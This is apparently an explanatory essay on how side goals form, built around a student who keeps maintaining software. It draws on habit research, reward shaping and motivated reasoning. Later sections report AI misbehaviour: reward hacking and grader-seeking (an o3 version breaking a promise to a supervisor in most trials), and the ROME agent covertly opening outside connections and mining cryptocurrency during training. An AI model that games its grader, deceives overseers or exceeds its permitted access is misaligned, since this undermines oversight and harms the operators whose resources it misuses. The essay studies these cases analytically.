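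| How she chooses | Effect of the win |
|---|---|
| She plans every choice | None, because every action is equally likely to lead to green |
| She repeats rewarded actions | She favours action 1 but not action 3 |
| She repeats rewarded goals and plans how to reach them | She favours action 3 too, because it also leads to blue |

Across several experiments, participants showed the pattern in the last row. Winning after they had aimed for blue made them more likely to aim for blue again by a different route, even though the win had nothing to do with blue.

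This answers the objection that cached values can't explain why the student would move the program to a new site, since she has never done that before. The cached value could be for the *goal* of looking after the program rather than for a familiar action, and she would then plan a new way to achieve that goal.

Habit may also explain why the student hasn't written the paper. Kool and colleagues suggest that cached values could determine which options people consider in detail. The student has never finished a short paper, so finishing one has never been rewarded at her desk and may not occur to her when she sits down to work. Kool and colleagues also predict that people will choose goals by habit less often when more is at stake, since people plan more when rewards are larger. If so, in the week before a thesis deadline the student should be more likely to reconsider how she spends her mornings.

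Habitual goal selection can't explain why the student pursued the goal the first time, because a goal needs a history of reward before an agent can select it out of habit. She might have had an older habit of helping anyone who asked, which the first bug report triggered. If not, some other mechanism must have started her on the program.

### Does a habitual goal behave like a habit?

"Habitual" may not mean the same thing here as it does for the overtrained rat. Cushman and Morris's participants chose goals based on past reward, without planning, but the experimenters didn't test whether they would keep choosing a goal that had lost its value. Sjoerds, Dietrich and colleagues (2016), in *Slips of Action and Sequential Decisions*, gave 28 people a task that measures reliance on cached values and a version of the devaluation test. People who relied more on cached values were no worse at withholding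 responses for devalued outcomes. The two tasks may measure different things, though with so few people the study could easily have missed a modest relationship.

Ballard, Waskom and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Reinforcement Creates Enduring Facilitation of Goal-directed Behavior*, looked directly for habits of pursuing a goal. In their example, someone in the habit of exercising may find a new gym or read about training, as well as repeat a fixed routine. Their 86 participants watched moving coloured shapes and, depending on a cue, reported the main colour, the main shape or the direction of movement. For each participant, correct answers on one of these three tasks earned money 85% of the time, compared with 15% for the other two. After six blocks of trials and a short break, participants did two more blocks knowing they could no longer earn anything.

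Participants remained more accurate under the rule that had brought high rewards, and about 1.7% faster. A model of their decisions suggested that they started on that rule sooner and applied it better. The researchers had also expected the rewarded rule to interfere with the others, as a habit would, but they found no sign of this once the rewards had stopped. Even while the rewards lasted, participants were no slower to switch away from the rewarded rule than to switch between the other two.

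If this applies to the student, having been thanked for past repairs would make a repair easier to begin than a chapter, even after the thanks stopped, but wouldn't make the repair harder to leave. However, a cue always specified which rule Ballard and colleagues' participants should use, so the experiment measured how readily they carried out a goal somebody else had selected, not whether they would have chosen the rewarded rule themselves.

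Goals of avoiding punishment may be harder to drop than goals of gaining reward. *Humans perseverate on punishment avoidance goals in multigoal reinforcement learning* reports that people avoid punishment less flexibly than they pursue reward. They didn't significantly reduce their avoidance even when the task called for it less often. The student may therefore keep answering reports for longer after complaints stop if she does it to avoid letting people down than if she does it to be thanked.

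### Sequences that run past their purpose

Habit can also take over after a person has chosen a goal. Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, argue that a habit is a series of actions that the agent has joined into a single unit. The agent plans which series to start, and the series then runs to its end without the agent checking the result of each step. In their example, someone decides on a restaurant across the road, which triggers a routine of walking to the crossing, looking left and walking across. After crossing, the person returns to planning to choose from the menu.

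Fifteen people played 270 rounds of a game that tested this idea. They pressed one of two keys to bring up one of two slot machines, then one of the same two keys to play it. Each key brought up its usual machine 70% of the time. Suppose a player presses left, then right, and wins. In the next round she presses left again, but the other machine comes up. She learned very little from her win about how to play this machine, but if "left, right" has become a unit, she will press right anyway.

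Players tended to do this. If they had only learned that the right-hand key was good, they would also have repeated it after starting the round with the other key, but they showed no general tendency to do so. Models in which planning selects whole sequences also fitted the players' choices better than models in which habit and planning compete at every step. Dezfouli and Balleine note that this doesn't rule out every explanation based on cached values.

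The student may sit down to write, open her laptop, then her email, then the bug reports, and start typing a reply. If this is a learned sequence, she decided only to sit down and write. She can then spend an hour on the program even though she had planned to work on the thesis that morning and never changed her mind.

Sequences like this usually end when something gets in the way. *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* (Wood, Mazar and Neal, 2021) describes a professor who heads for the door he has used for years, although he knows it is closed for renovation. When he realises his mistake, he walks to another entrance. Habit took him to the wrong door, but it didn't make him want to get through it. The student's case would be similar if the bug reports failed to load and she simply went back to her chapter.

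A stored *plan* can last longer, because an agent may get no clear signal that the plan is out of date. Maisto, Friston and Pezzulo (2019), in *Caching mechanisms for habit formation in Active Inference*, simulated a rat looking for food in a maze with four possible locations. Working out the best route every time took a lot of computation, so they let the rat store how good each plan had been and reuse the results. This worked well as long as the food stayed in the same place. When the food moved, the rat kept going to the old place unless it recognised that its situation had changed, in which case it could return to planning.

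The simulation suggests how a sensible decision could turn into a side goal, though it can't show that people work this way. Suppose the student decided to spend her Fridays on the program during the six weeks she was waiting for measurements. If she stored that decision and didn't notice that the reason for it no longer applied, she could still be spending her Fridays on it in the eighth month. She would plan her repairs carefully, but the choice to make them would be out of date. Asking her why she still does this might be enough to stop her.

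### Habits that bring goals within reach

Habits also determine where people spend their time and what they come across. The student's habit of checking email before work doesn't involve any goal of maintaining software, but it means she reads each bug report while the stranger still needs help, at the one time of day when she is free to help. If she checked her email only on Friday evenings, most of the strangers would have found a way round the problem before she read about it, and she might never have become a maintainer.

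In this case the habit only gives her the opportunity, and something else, such as a distressed message, has to make her take it. The explanation is modest, but it avoids the difficulty about definitions, because the habit itself can be as insensitive to its outcome as a rat's lever pressing. A researcher could test it by emailing bug reports to some new maintainers and making others log in to a separate site to read theirs. If habits of this kind matter, more of the first group should go on to do work that nobody asked them to do.

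Repetition may also lead people to adopt a goal indirectly. Wood and Rünger (2016) note that people who do something often tend to infer from this that they must have intended to do it.

### How long a habit takes to form

Habits form too slowly to explain the student's first repairs. *How are habits formed* (Lally et al., 2010) asked 96 volunteers to choose something to eat, drink or do every day after the same cue, such as breakfast. Over 84 days, the volunteers regularly rated how automatic it felt. The ratings typically rose quickly at first and then levelled off. The median time to get close to the plateau was 66 days, with a range of 18 to 254 days. Times longer than the 84-day study are projections.

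*Time to Form a Habit* (Singh, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed experiments on health habits and found similar median times for a habit to form, between 59 and 66 days. The mean times were much longer, at 106 to 154 days, because some people took far longer than most. Individual times ranged from 4 to 335 days. These studies measured habits with questionnaires about how automatic a behaviour feels, so they don't show whether people would continue if the outcome lost its value.

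Eight months, or about 240 days, would be long enough for most people to form a habit of opening bug reports. But for the first few weeks, and perhaps months, the student must have had some other reason for answering them.

### Failed attempts to create habits in the laboratory

If repetition turns goal-directed actions into habits in people, researchers should be able to create habits by giving people more practice. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues reported doing this. They trained 31 people to press keys for two snacks, some for one day and others for three, then let them eat one of the snacks until they were full. People with three days of training were more likely to keep pressing for the snack they no longer wanted.

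De Wit and colleagues then failed to show an effect of extra practice in five experiments, two of which repeated Tricomi's. In one of the others, 74 students learned to press a pedal to prevent a mild electric shock to the left or right wrist. Some had two practice trials with each signal and others had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that it was safe. Students with more practice were no more likely to keep pressing the pedal for that wrist.

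*The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) reports three more failures, using a different test. Participants spent three days learning that pressing a key made a reward more likely. When the experimenters then made pressing reduce the chance of a reward, these participants cut back as much as people with less training.

One possible conclusion is that people have few habits of the kind found in rats. The psychologists Arie Kruglanski and Ewa Szumowska went further in 2020 and argued that goals drive all habitual behaviour. On their view, the professor walks to the closed door because he still has the goal of using it. If they are right, a habit can never start a goal, because every habit already has a goal behind it.

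Wood, Mazar and Neal reply that nobody could refute this claim, because whenever researchers rule out one hidden goal, a theorist can suggest another. Revealed preference has the same weakness. They also cite evidence that strong habits don't depend on the goals researchers have measured. Students with a strong habit of taking the bus kept taking it whether they thought of the trip as getting to school or as reducing their carbon footprint. In another experiment, hungry people who had been trained extensively to choose carrots kept choosing them over M&Ms, whatever their measured attitudes to the two foods.

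The reply is a convincing argument against the claim that every habit must serve a goal, but it does less to explain why extra practice had no effect in the devaluation experiments. The bus riders may have had no better way to get to school, which would have given them a good reason to keep taking the bus however they described it. A simpler explanation for the failures is that three days of practice is too short, since everyday habits typically take about two months to form. But three days was enough in Tricomi's original experiment, and researchers are unlikely to pay volunteers to press a key for two months.

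De Wit and colleagues suggest that weak planning may explain why people with compulsive disorders often fail devaluation tests. Researchers have tended to blame strong habits, but that explanation is less likely if practice doesn't produce such failures in healthy people. The student, too, may answer bug reports at ten at night because she is too tired to think ahead. If so, she would do it mostly in the evenings, and eight months of repetition would make little difference. If she has a strong habit, she would do it just as readily after a good night's sleep.

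### Cues that might start a goal without awareness

Psychologists have also claimed that a cue can activate a goal, rather than a fixed response, without the person noticing, which is called *goal priming*. In *The automated will*, Bargh and colleagues (2001) gave people a word-search puzzle containing either neutral words or words such as "strive" and "attain". Those who had seen the achievement words did better on later puzzles. In *Preparing and Motivating Behavior Outside of Awareness*, Aarts, Custers and Marien (2008) flashed words about exertion too briefly for people to read. People then put more effort into squeezing a hand grip if visible positive words had accompanied the hidden ones. On this account, a cue makes people pursue a goal when they already associate the goal with something good.

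A person pursuing a primed goal should change methods when the old ones stop working, whereas a person acting from habit keeps repeating them. Wood, Mazar and Neal describe a study by Hassin and colleagues in which the correct choices in a task changed several times without warning. People primed with achievement words adapted, while people without priming kept making choices that had stopped working. If the effect is real, priming comes closer to starting a side goal than any habit of action does, because the primed person would look for new ways to reach the goal.

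The evidence for priming is mixed. Weingarten and colleagues (2016), in *From primed concepts to action*, combined 352 effects from experiments that exposed people to words incidentally, and found an average effect of about 0.35 standard deviations. They judged that publication bias had inflated this estimate only slightly. But Harris and colleagues (2013), in *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects*, repeated two of Bargh's experiments, with 98 and 66 people, and found no effect in either. An average over many small published experiments can look solid even if some of the best-known ones can't be reproduced, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on the 0.35 figure.

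Even if priming worked reliably, it would explain only part of how side goals begin. The experiments measured behaviour within a single session. Weingarten and colleagues also found stronger effects for goals that people valued more, which suggests that priming mostly activates goals people already have. Seeing a stranger's name in her inbox might therefore reactivate the student's goal of maintaining the program, if she already had that goal. But a bug report is an open request for help, and she knows she is reading it, so we don't need a hidden cue to explain her reply.

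### Which of the student's choices habit can explain

Habit explains the student's choice to maintain the program, which she never judged worth the effort, better than it explains her other choices. It can explain why she turns to the bug reports each morning without weighing them against her thesis. If she selects the goal itself by habit, it can also explain why she is willing to find new ways of pursuing it. It can't explain what she did in the first few weeks, unless she already had a habit of helping people who asked.

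Habit only indirectly explains why she hasn't written the paper. Her morning habits leave little room for a new activity, and she has never pursued this goal, so no past reward brings it to mind. But she has thought about the paper many times and approved of it, and habit doesn't explain why she made no plan to write it then.

Neither putting the program online nor leaving it in its old language needs a habit to explain it.

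A change of surroundings could show how much of the student's maintenance work is habit. If she spent a month at another university, with a different desk and daily routine, most of the cues for opening the bug reports would be gone, and a habit of action should weaken at once. If she still rearranged her new routine to make time for the program, she would be pursuing a goal that no longer depended on the setting where it began.

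## How do reward signals give a side goal its pull?

The student gets a thank-you within hours of most repairs but waits months for any sign that her thesis is going well. If thanks act on her as a reward signal, they strengthen whatever she was doing or thinking just before they arrived. Reinforcement learning has exact rules for this strengthening, so we can calculate how much value a means gains from the reward that follows it and how long it keeps that value after the reward stops.

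### Value borrowed from a later reward

Learning agents usually count a later reward for less than an immediate one. With a discount of 0.9, each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. Suppose that running the program gives the student clean data one step later, and that clean data brings a reward of 10. Running the program is then worth 0.9 × 10, or 9. Opening her laptop, one step earlier still, is worth 0.9 × 9, or 8.1. An agent with cached values stores these numbers without storing the reason for them, and corrects them a little each time it repeats the step:

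new value = old value + learning rate × (what the step led to − old value)

"What the step led to" is the reward that followed, or the cached value of the next step, after discounting. The difference in brackets is the *prediction error*.

Now suppose the student's data are clean, so running the program no longer brings reward. With a learning rate of 0.1, each run removes a tenth of the remaining value.

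| Runs since the reward stopped | Value of running the program | Value of opening the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 6.0 |
| 20 | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| 40 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

After ten runs, the program still has about a third of its old value, although it was useless in every run. The value of opening the laptop falls more slowly, because it depends on the program's value and can fall only after that has fallen. The early steps of a routine can therefore keep attracting an agent for some time after the later steps have stopped doing so.

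This can explain a side goal that outlives its use by a few weeks, but not by eight months. If the student ran the program once a day for 240 days without reward, its value would drop below a billionth of a point. For a slower learner, with a learning rate of 0.01, the program would still be worth about 0.8, but that is less than a tenth of its starting value, and the student would choose a thesis chapter over the program if the chapter were worth more than that.

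The exception is a goal the agent has stopped pursuing. A cached value changes only when the agent takes the step again, so such a goal can keep its old value indefinitely. Allport's banker, who still longs for the sea, may be an example. He hasn't been to sea for years, so no disappointing voyages have lowered his estimate. The student, however, works on her program every day, so if its value were only borrowed, her estimate would have fallen by now.

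### When the means pays for itself

A side goal can last if the means brings a reward of its own. Suppose an agent can finish its task now for a reward of 10, after which nothing more happens, or it can keep returning to a checkpoint that was meant to guide it towards the finish. The checkpoint gives a bonus of 2 every second step, starting now. With a discount of 0.95, collecting the bonus for ever is worth

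2 + 2 × 0.95² + 2 × 0.95⁴ + … = 2 ÷ (1 − 0.95²) ≈ 20.5

This is about twice as much as finishing, so the agent never finishes. More experience won't cure it, because its estimate is correct.

In this example, the patient agent gets stuck collecting bonuses, although people often blame side goals on impatience. With a discount factor of 0.85, the bonuses would be worth only about 7.2, so the agent would take the reward of 10. The two options are equal at a discount factor of about 0.89.

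Giving an agent extra rewards for steps on the way to a goal is called *shaping*, a term from animal training. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, had an agent learn to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. When the agent was rewarded for making progress towards the goal, it rode in a loop. The bicycle gets closer to the goal on one half of a loop, which earns the reward, and moves away on the other half, which brings no penalty if the designer rewards only progress.

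The student is rewarded in the same way. She gets thanked each time she closes a bug report, and she keeps that reward when a new report arrives. Finishing the thesis brings a larger reward, but only once.

### Bonuses that leave the goal alone

A year after the bicycle paper, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. The designer gives every state a number, called its *potential* and written Φ, for how promising the state is. The bonus for moving from state *s* to state *s′* must then be

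bonus = discount × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

When an agent adds up its discounted bonuses along any route, each later state's potential is added once and subtracted once, leaving only the potential of the starting state. The bonuses therefore change the value of every plan from that state by the same amount, so the best plan stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any bonus without this form changes what the agent should do in some environment, and they traced several known failures of shaping to such bonuses.

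In the checkpoint example, suppose the checkpoint has a potential of 2 and everywhere else has a potential of 0. Arriving gives a reward of 0.95 × 2, or 1.9. Leaving gives a reward of −2, which is discounted to −1.9 because it comes one step later. The round trip adds no net reward, so the agent finishes its task.

Wiewiora (2011) connected this result to cached values by proving that a learner given safe bonuses makes exactly the same updates as one that gets no bonuses but starts with the potentials already added to its estimates. A safe bonus therefore acts like a favourable initial estimate, which experience corrects, much as it reduced the value of the program in the table. An unsafe bonus can be earned again on every visit, so experience only confirms the favourable estimate.

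The student's thanks would be safe only if each new bug report made her feel as bad as closing the last one made her feel good. She would then be rewarded for the state of the program rather than for repairing it. Some maintainers probably do feel this way about a full inbox, and the theory implies that they should find it easier to stop.

### Rewards that mistake a means for an end

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies agents whose reward comes from observing people. Such an agent may mistake a means for an end without anyone noticing, whereas the designer of the checkpoint bonus knew that the checkpoint was a means. Suppose Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant that assumes people choose only what they find rewarding will conclude that she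 likes vegetables.

Their main example has three states. In a waiting state, the agent earns 0 per step. From there it can move to a means, which gives a reward of −1, and then to the goal. The goal gives a large reward and sends the agent back to the waiting state, usually for a long time. Suppose the goal gives 100 and the wait lasts 100 steps on average (these numbers are invented). A full cycle then takes 102 steps and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step.

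Now suppose the designer mistakenly gives the means a reward of 5 instead of its true value of −1. An agent that stays at the means earns 5 per step, while one that completes the whole cycle earns 105 in 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step. The agent therefore stays at the means, where its true reward is −1 on every step, the worst possible result. With these numbers, any reward for the means above about 1, a hundredth of the goal's reward, has this effect.

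Marklund and colleagues define *conflation* as using a reward that mixes the true reward with the value of each state, meaning how much future reward the state promises. Apart from changes of scale, the mistaken reward is

(1 − β) × true reward + β × value

where β, the degree of conflation, lies above 0 and goes up to 1. They proved that in this example even a slight degree of conflation produces the worst result if the goal pays enough and the wait is long enough.

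Learning from people's choices can produce extreme conflation. A person who understands the example would much rather be at the means than in the waiting state, because the goal comes next. With the waiting state's value set at 0, the means has a value of about 97 and the goal about 99, although their true rewards are −1 and 100. If the person compares single steps and the learner assumes each choice shows what is rewarding now, it will learn the values instead of the rewards. It will then treat the means as nearly as good as the goal, with the added advantage that the agent can stay at the means.

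The theorem covers only this one example, and Marklund and colleagues say that their definition is probably too strict for real settings. They suggest more tentatively that conflation does most harm when the agent can't often reach the truly rewarding states but can return as often as it likes to states that are valuable only for what they lead to. For example, a student can earn a doctorate only once but can find a bug to fix on any day.

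If a designer sets the wrong reward value, a trained agent that stays at the means is doing what its reward favours. It has a side goal only in the sense that it has departed from the goal its designer intended. But the student chose her own main goal, so applying this arithmetic to her requires an account of what serves as reward in a person.

### Wanting something without liking it

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has argued for decades that *liking*, the pleasure of getting something, is separate from *wanting*, the motivation to go after it. His evidence comes largely from animals in which one changes without the other. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, stop seeking food and will starve beside it, but they still lick their lips as other rats do when sugar is put on their tongues. Mice bred to have extra dopamine run faster towards a sweet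 reward but show no sign of enjoying it more.

Berridge and Terry Robinson applied the distinction to addiction. On their theory, drugs make the brain's wanting system oversensitive, so a user may crave a drug more and more while enjoying it less. A milder version could apply to the student and her bug reports. She might feel drawn to her inbox at ten at night but get little pleasure from it. If so, pointing out that she doesn't enjoy maintenance much wouldn't help. She could check by rating how much she wants to open the reports and, an hour later, how much she liked doing it. If her ratings for wanting hold steady over the months while those for liking fall, Berridge's distinction fits her well.

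Wanting doesn't always come from a cached value, either. Berridge and Mike Robinson taught rats that a lever signalled a squirt of intensely salty water, and the rats learned to avoid it. When the researchers then made the rats short of sodium for the first time in their lives, the rats went straight to the lever, before they had tasted the salt in that state. A cached value would still have been negative, so the rats' brains must have combined the cue with the state of their bodies at that moment.

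### Rewards that people set themselves

People work for many things unrelated to food or salt. In 2022 Samuel McDougle and colleagues reported that an arbitrary, otherwise worthless picture can act as a reward if a person is trying to get it. Participants learned which choices produced the goal picture much as people learn which choices earn points, and reward areas of the brain responded to the picture in a similar way. This shows that a goal can create a reward, but because the experimenters chose the pictures, it doesn't show that people's own goals do so just as strongly.

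If progress toward a self-chosen goal is rewarding in itself, adopting a side goal helps to sustain it. Once the student has decided to clear ten reports this week, clearing each one is rewarding even if nobody thanks her, which makes her more likely to set the same goal next week. This would explain why she continues through a month in which nobody writes to her, but not why she adopted the goal in the first place.

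In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2026) discuss where rewards come from in living things. Engineers give an artificial agent its reward. Theories based on *homeostasis*, the regulation of the body's internal state, hold that an animal finds something rewarding when it brings temperature, water or salt back towards a set point. These theories leave the set points to evolution. Hamidi and Deacon add that a bodily drive is more like a minimum to meet than a score to maximise, because falling below the minimum is fatal and exceeding it brings little benefit.

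A side goal can last for as long as its reward keeps coming if the agent never gets enough of that reward. Someone who starts cooking because she is hungry will stop when she has eaten, but there may be no amount of gratitude that would satisfy the student.

### Which idea gets the credit?

By the time a thank-you arrives, the student has opened her email, read some code, found a mistake, and written a polite reply. What she comes to want depends on which of these actions her brain connects with the reward. Researchers call the problem of making this connection *credit assignment*.

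On one account, when something unexpectedly good happens, the brain marks whatever learned concepts are in mind, such as "my program" or "helping someone", as good. Later thoughts that contain those concepts then become more attractive. This process is automatic and can go wrong. For example, a person with flu may feel a flutter in her stomach on a first date and attribute it to love. Some pairings are also easier to learn than others. Rats quickly learn to fear a sound that comes before a shock and to avoid a taste that comes before nausea, but they have great trouble learning to associate a sound with nausea or a taste with a shock.

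If the credit went to clicking on the inbox, the student would have a habit of clicking. If it went to "my program being in good shape", she would also be drawn to new plans that include this concept, such as moving the program to another site. If it went to "being thanked", she ought to be just as happy answering questions on a forum.

This account also implies that the brain doesn't distinguish means from ends. A person first takes out her phone to read messages. After enough repetitions, the thought of taking out the phone becomes attractive by itself, and she does it without knowing why. Nothing in the brain marks this attraction as derived from the attraction of reading messages. She can still work out that she has no use for the phone, but only if she stops to think about it.

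The same mechanism can also lead from liking an idea to acting on it. Suppose her brain already marks the concept of a well-kept program as good. An idle thought about it is mildly attractive. A thought about how she might fix the date formats makes the good outcome seem more likely, so it is a small pleasant surprise, and her brain holds on to it. A thought about opening the file right now is better still. Each step towards a workable plan produces a positive prediction error and each step back a negative one, so musing tends to turn into planning, and planning into action. Thoughts about the unwritten paper don't develop this way, because finishing a paper has never taught her brain to value the idea.

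This explanation of how evaluation leads to pursuit is unusually specific and may be right, but it is mostly conjecture. The part about musing and planning rests more on introspection than on experiments, and it seems to predict too much action. People daydream about pleasant things for years, in growing detail, without making plans. A defender could say that the next concrete step usually brings an unpleasant thought, which stops the progression. That is plausible for writing the paper, which starts with an empty page.

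### Moving towards what will feel better

The psychologist Amitai Shenhav thinks explanations of why people act should start with affect, rather than with reward or goals. By *affect* he means any sense of good or bad, however slight. *The Affective Gradient Hypothesis (Amitai Shenhav)* (Hadi, 2026) reports a talk in which he argued that people do things because they expect to feel better or to avoid feeling worse. In his account, a person at each moment represents a few situations she might end up in, how each would feel, and what she could do to make it more or less likely. She moves towards the better ones. When an observer says she has switched goals, the only change is in which anticipated feelings pull hardest.

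Shenhav objects that other theories take the goal as given. In laboratory tasks, the experimenter supplies the goal, so a model of the task can leave out how people select one. When he asked specialists in goal-directed behaviour how people select goals, they told him they didn't know.

Halfway through a lecture, a listener doesn't keep deciding to stay, but if she imagined walking out, she would at once feel how awful it would be. Shenhav's group calls this an *affective cliff*. The student may face one when she thinks about stopping work on the program, because she can picture a stranger whose data she has abandoned. She may not face one when she neglects the paper, since nobody is waiting for it and a day without writing it feels like any other day.

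Some evidence supports the asymmetry. A student of Shenhav's asked people to list their goals for the next day and rate how they would feel about the results of achieving and of not achieving each one. The bad feelings people expected from not achieving a goal were a better predictor of which goals they pursued than the good feelings they expected from achieving it. Because people gave these ratings beforehand, the explanation isn't circular in the way that revealed preference is. But people rated only goals they had already listed, so the study doesn't show how a goal gets on the list.

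In the discussion that Hadi reports, Rosa Cao asked whether this was simply reinforcement learning with affect as the thing to maximise. Shenhav partly agreed, but said his agent doesn't need a stored value for every action it might take, only a feeling about the few outcomes it is considering. That makes the theory better at explaining sudden changes than slow ones. When a distressed message arrives, the student considers a new outcome and responds. But if she is drawn to her inbox on a quiet morning when it is empty, the theory can explain this only by some feeling she is anticipating.

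Berridge's animals are harder to explain on Shenhav's view that anticipated affect drives all behaviour. A user who craves a drug he no longer expects to enjoy is not obviously seeking a better feeling. Shenhav can reply that going without would feel worse, and often it would. But someone might still pursue a thing while expecting no pleasure from getting it and no distress from missing it. If such cases are common, anticipated affect does not drive all behaviour. The student's notes on wanting and liking would be relevant if she also wrote down how she expected to feel if she left the reports until Friday.

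### Do agents pursue reward, or what reward has strengthened?

De Font Reaulx points out in a set of slides that theories applying reinforcement learning to people require reward to play two roles. It has to be a simple signal that updates the agent, and it also has to be what the agent is trying to get. But the signal that updates the agent could differ from what the agent is trying to get. For example, being thanked might train a student to care about her program without her caring much about thanks.

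Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argued that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning would not come to value their reward signal primarily and for its own sake. If a robot is rewarded for putting rubbish away, the reward strengthens the computations that led it to recognise the rubbish and pick it up. The robot becomes disposed to put rubbish away, but may have no concept of reward. Turner concluded that reward is better understood as something that shapes an agent than as a measure of what the agent wants.

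The 2025 *behavioral selection model* implies that training alone can't determine which motives an agent ends up with. It treats an agent as a collection of patterns of thought, each of which gains influence when the behaviour it causes earns reward. Very different motives can cause the same behaviour. For example, one software maintainer might answer bug reports because she wants thanks, another because she wants a reputation that will get her a job in three years, and a third because of a dozen small dispositions, such as replying to polite people and disliking untidy code. If all three answer the same reports and get the same thanks, the thanks strengthen their motives equally. They would behave differently only in a new situation, for instance if users began thanking people for quick answers, whether or not they were right.

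On this model, what an agent wants depends partly on which motives were easy to acquire. A single general motive may be simpler to learn than a dozen specific ones, while specific ones are quicker to act on. A motive can also lose its original purpose through disuse. If reputation and thanks never conflict for the second maintainer, nothing maintains her interest in reputation, and she may end up wanting only the thanks. The model assumes that reward has had time to shape the agent's motives, but an agent that was once caught taking a short cut may never try it again, however much reward it would have brought.

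In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model does what it believes its *grader* rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's answers. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded completing a task at any cost and company leadership that wanted honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. Each copy then took a test in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using that tool.

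The researchers tried this on an earlier and a later version of OpenAI's o3 model, both from a training run that left out safety training. The earlier version broke its promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For the later version, the figures were 87% and 9%. More training by reward had made the model's behaviour depend much more on its beliefs about what earns reward.

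Comparing two opposite beliefs makes the result persuasive. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the shorter account of the work, explains that a model reading about a grader's preference for some style of code might adopt the style because it assumes users like it too, or because it read about the style recently. Neither reason would explain why the model sided with the grader against someone else in both versions.

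The finding counts against the idea that trained agents never come to represent reward, but less clearly against Turner's actual claim. Højmark and colleagues don't distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it for some further purpose. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained a model in 80 environments where it could cheat. The model went to great lengths for a high score whenever there was a grader to satisfy. Where there was no clear grader, it behaved as its developers intended, and they found no sign that it wanted reward beyond the current task. This looks like a motive that reward had strengthened in certain settings and that happened to be about reward.

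There is also evidence that reward can strengthen behavior that earns no reward. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a language-model agent that earned a bonus of 0.02 for each message it sent during part of each round. The agent learned to send duplicate messages, and late in training it also began writing duplicate entries in its diary, which earned nothing. Pursuit of the bonus doesn't explain the diary entries. More likely, the reward had strengthened the agent's general tendency to repeat itself, which also affected the diary.

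The two sides of the dispute are less opposed than they look, because reward strengthens whatever came before it, and in an agent that can think about reward, that can include an interest in reward. Whether the student has developed this interest depends on her, and the method of Højmark and colleagues suggests a way to find out. Suppose she believes that her users need accurate dates, and then learns that they mostly send thanks for attractive charts. She is working for the thanks if she turns to charts, but if she keeps fixing dates, the thanks have given her a goal that no longer depends on them.

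### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

A case from a real training run shows how hard it is to infer a goal from odd behaviour. *Let It Flow* (2025) is a technical report on ROME, a language model trained to do software tasks by using tools and running code. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach machines on the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

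The team first suspected a faulty setting or an intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several runs, so they compared the alert times with their training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was calling tools and executing code, and the logs showed that the agent had issued the commands responsible. In one episode it had opened a hidden connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. It had also diverted processors from training to mining. None of this was requested in the task instructions or needed to complete the tasks.

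The logs are good evidence that the agent, not an intruder, ran the commands. The team inferred that such behaviour can arise spontaneously when reinforcement learning optimises an agent that uses tools, and called the events "instrumental side effects". The term is confusing because an instrumental action is a means to something and a side effect is not. If mining was a means, the report doesn't identify the end it served. Mining could in principle pay for more computing power, which is useful for many purposes, but nothing in the account indicates that the agent tried to collect or spend any money.

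The account also doesn't connect the mining with reward. As with the checkpoint bonus, mining would become a lasting side goal if it earned reward each time, or if it regularly led to something that did. But ROME's software tasks were checked with tests, and mining would not help code pass them. The description of the incident covers commands and network traffic, but not whether those episodes scored higher than others or what reasoning came before the commands. The agent may have been trying out actions more or less at random, as learning agents must. Or it may have been reproducing the kind of command sequence it had seen in the roughly one million code repositories it learned from.

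The repeated violations suggest more than a single accident, but either a learned pattern or a goal could explain them. To tell the two apart, the team could have blocked the mining software in a sealed copy of the environment and watched what the agent did next. Going back to its task would have shown that mining was a learned pattern. If the agent had instead neglected its task to look for another mining program, or another machine to run it on, there would be a reason to call mining a goal.

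## Can reasoning talk an agent into a side goal?

Habit and reward can draw the student to the bug reports without changing what she thinks of them. But by the eighth month she may also argue to herself that a well-known program would help her find a job, and that an hour tonight makes no difference to a thesis that takes years. Both claims are partly true. If she believes them because she wants to open the reports, psychologists would call this *motivated reasoning*.

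### Wanting a conclusion is not enough

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguished people who want to reach an accurate conclusion, whatever it is, from people who want to reach a particular one. People in the second group search their memories for beliefs that support the conclusion they want, and sometimes combine these into new beliefs. They don't notice that they would have remembered different things if they had wanted a different answer. For example, someone who wants to believe she will do well at university may recall more of her successes than her failures.

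Kunda also found that people draw the conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that would convince a dispassionate observer. Richard Holton's *We don't torture* (2017) mentions a finding that fits this. People will take a can of Coca-Cola from a shared refrigerator but won't take a dollar bill from a plate in the same refrigerator, although the bill is worth less. Presumably it is easier to believe that taking a drink isn't stealing.

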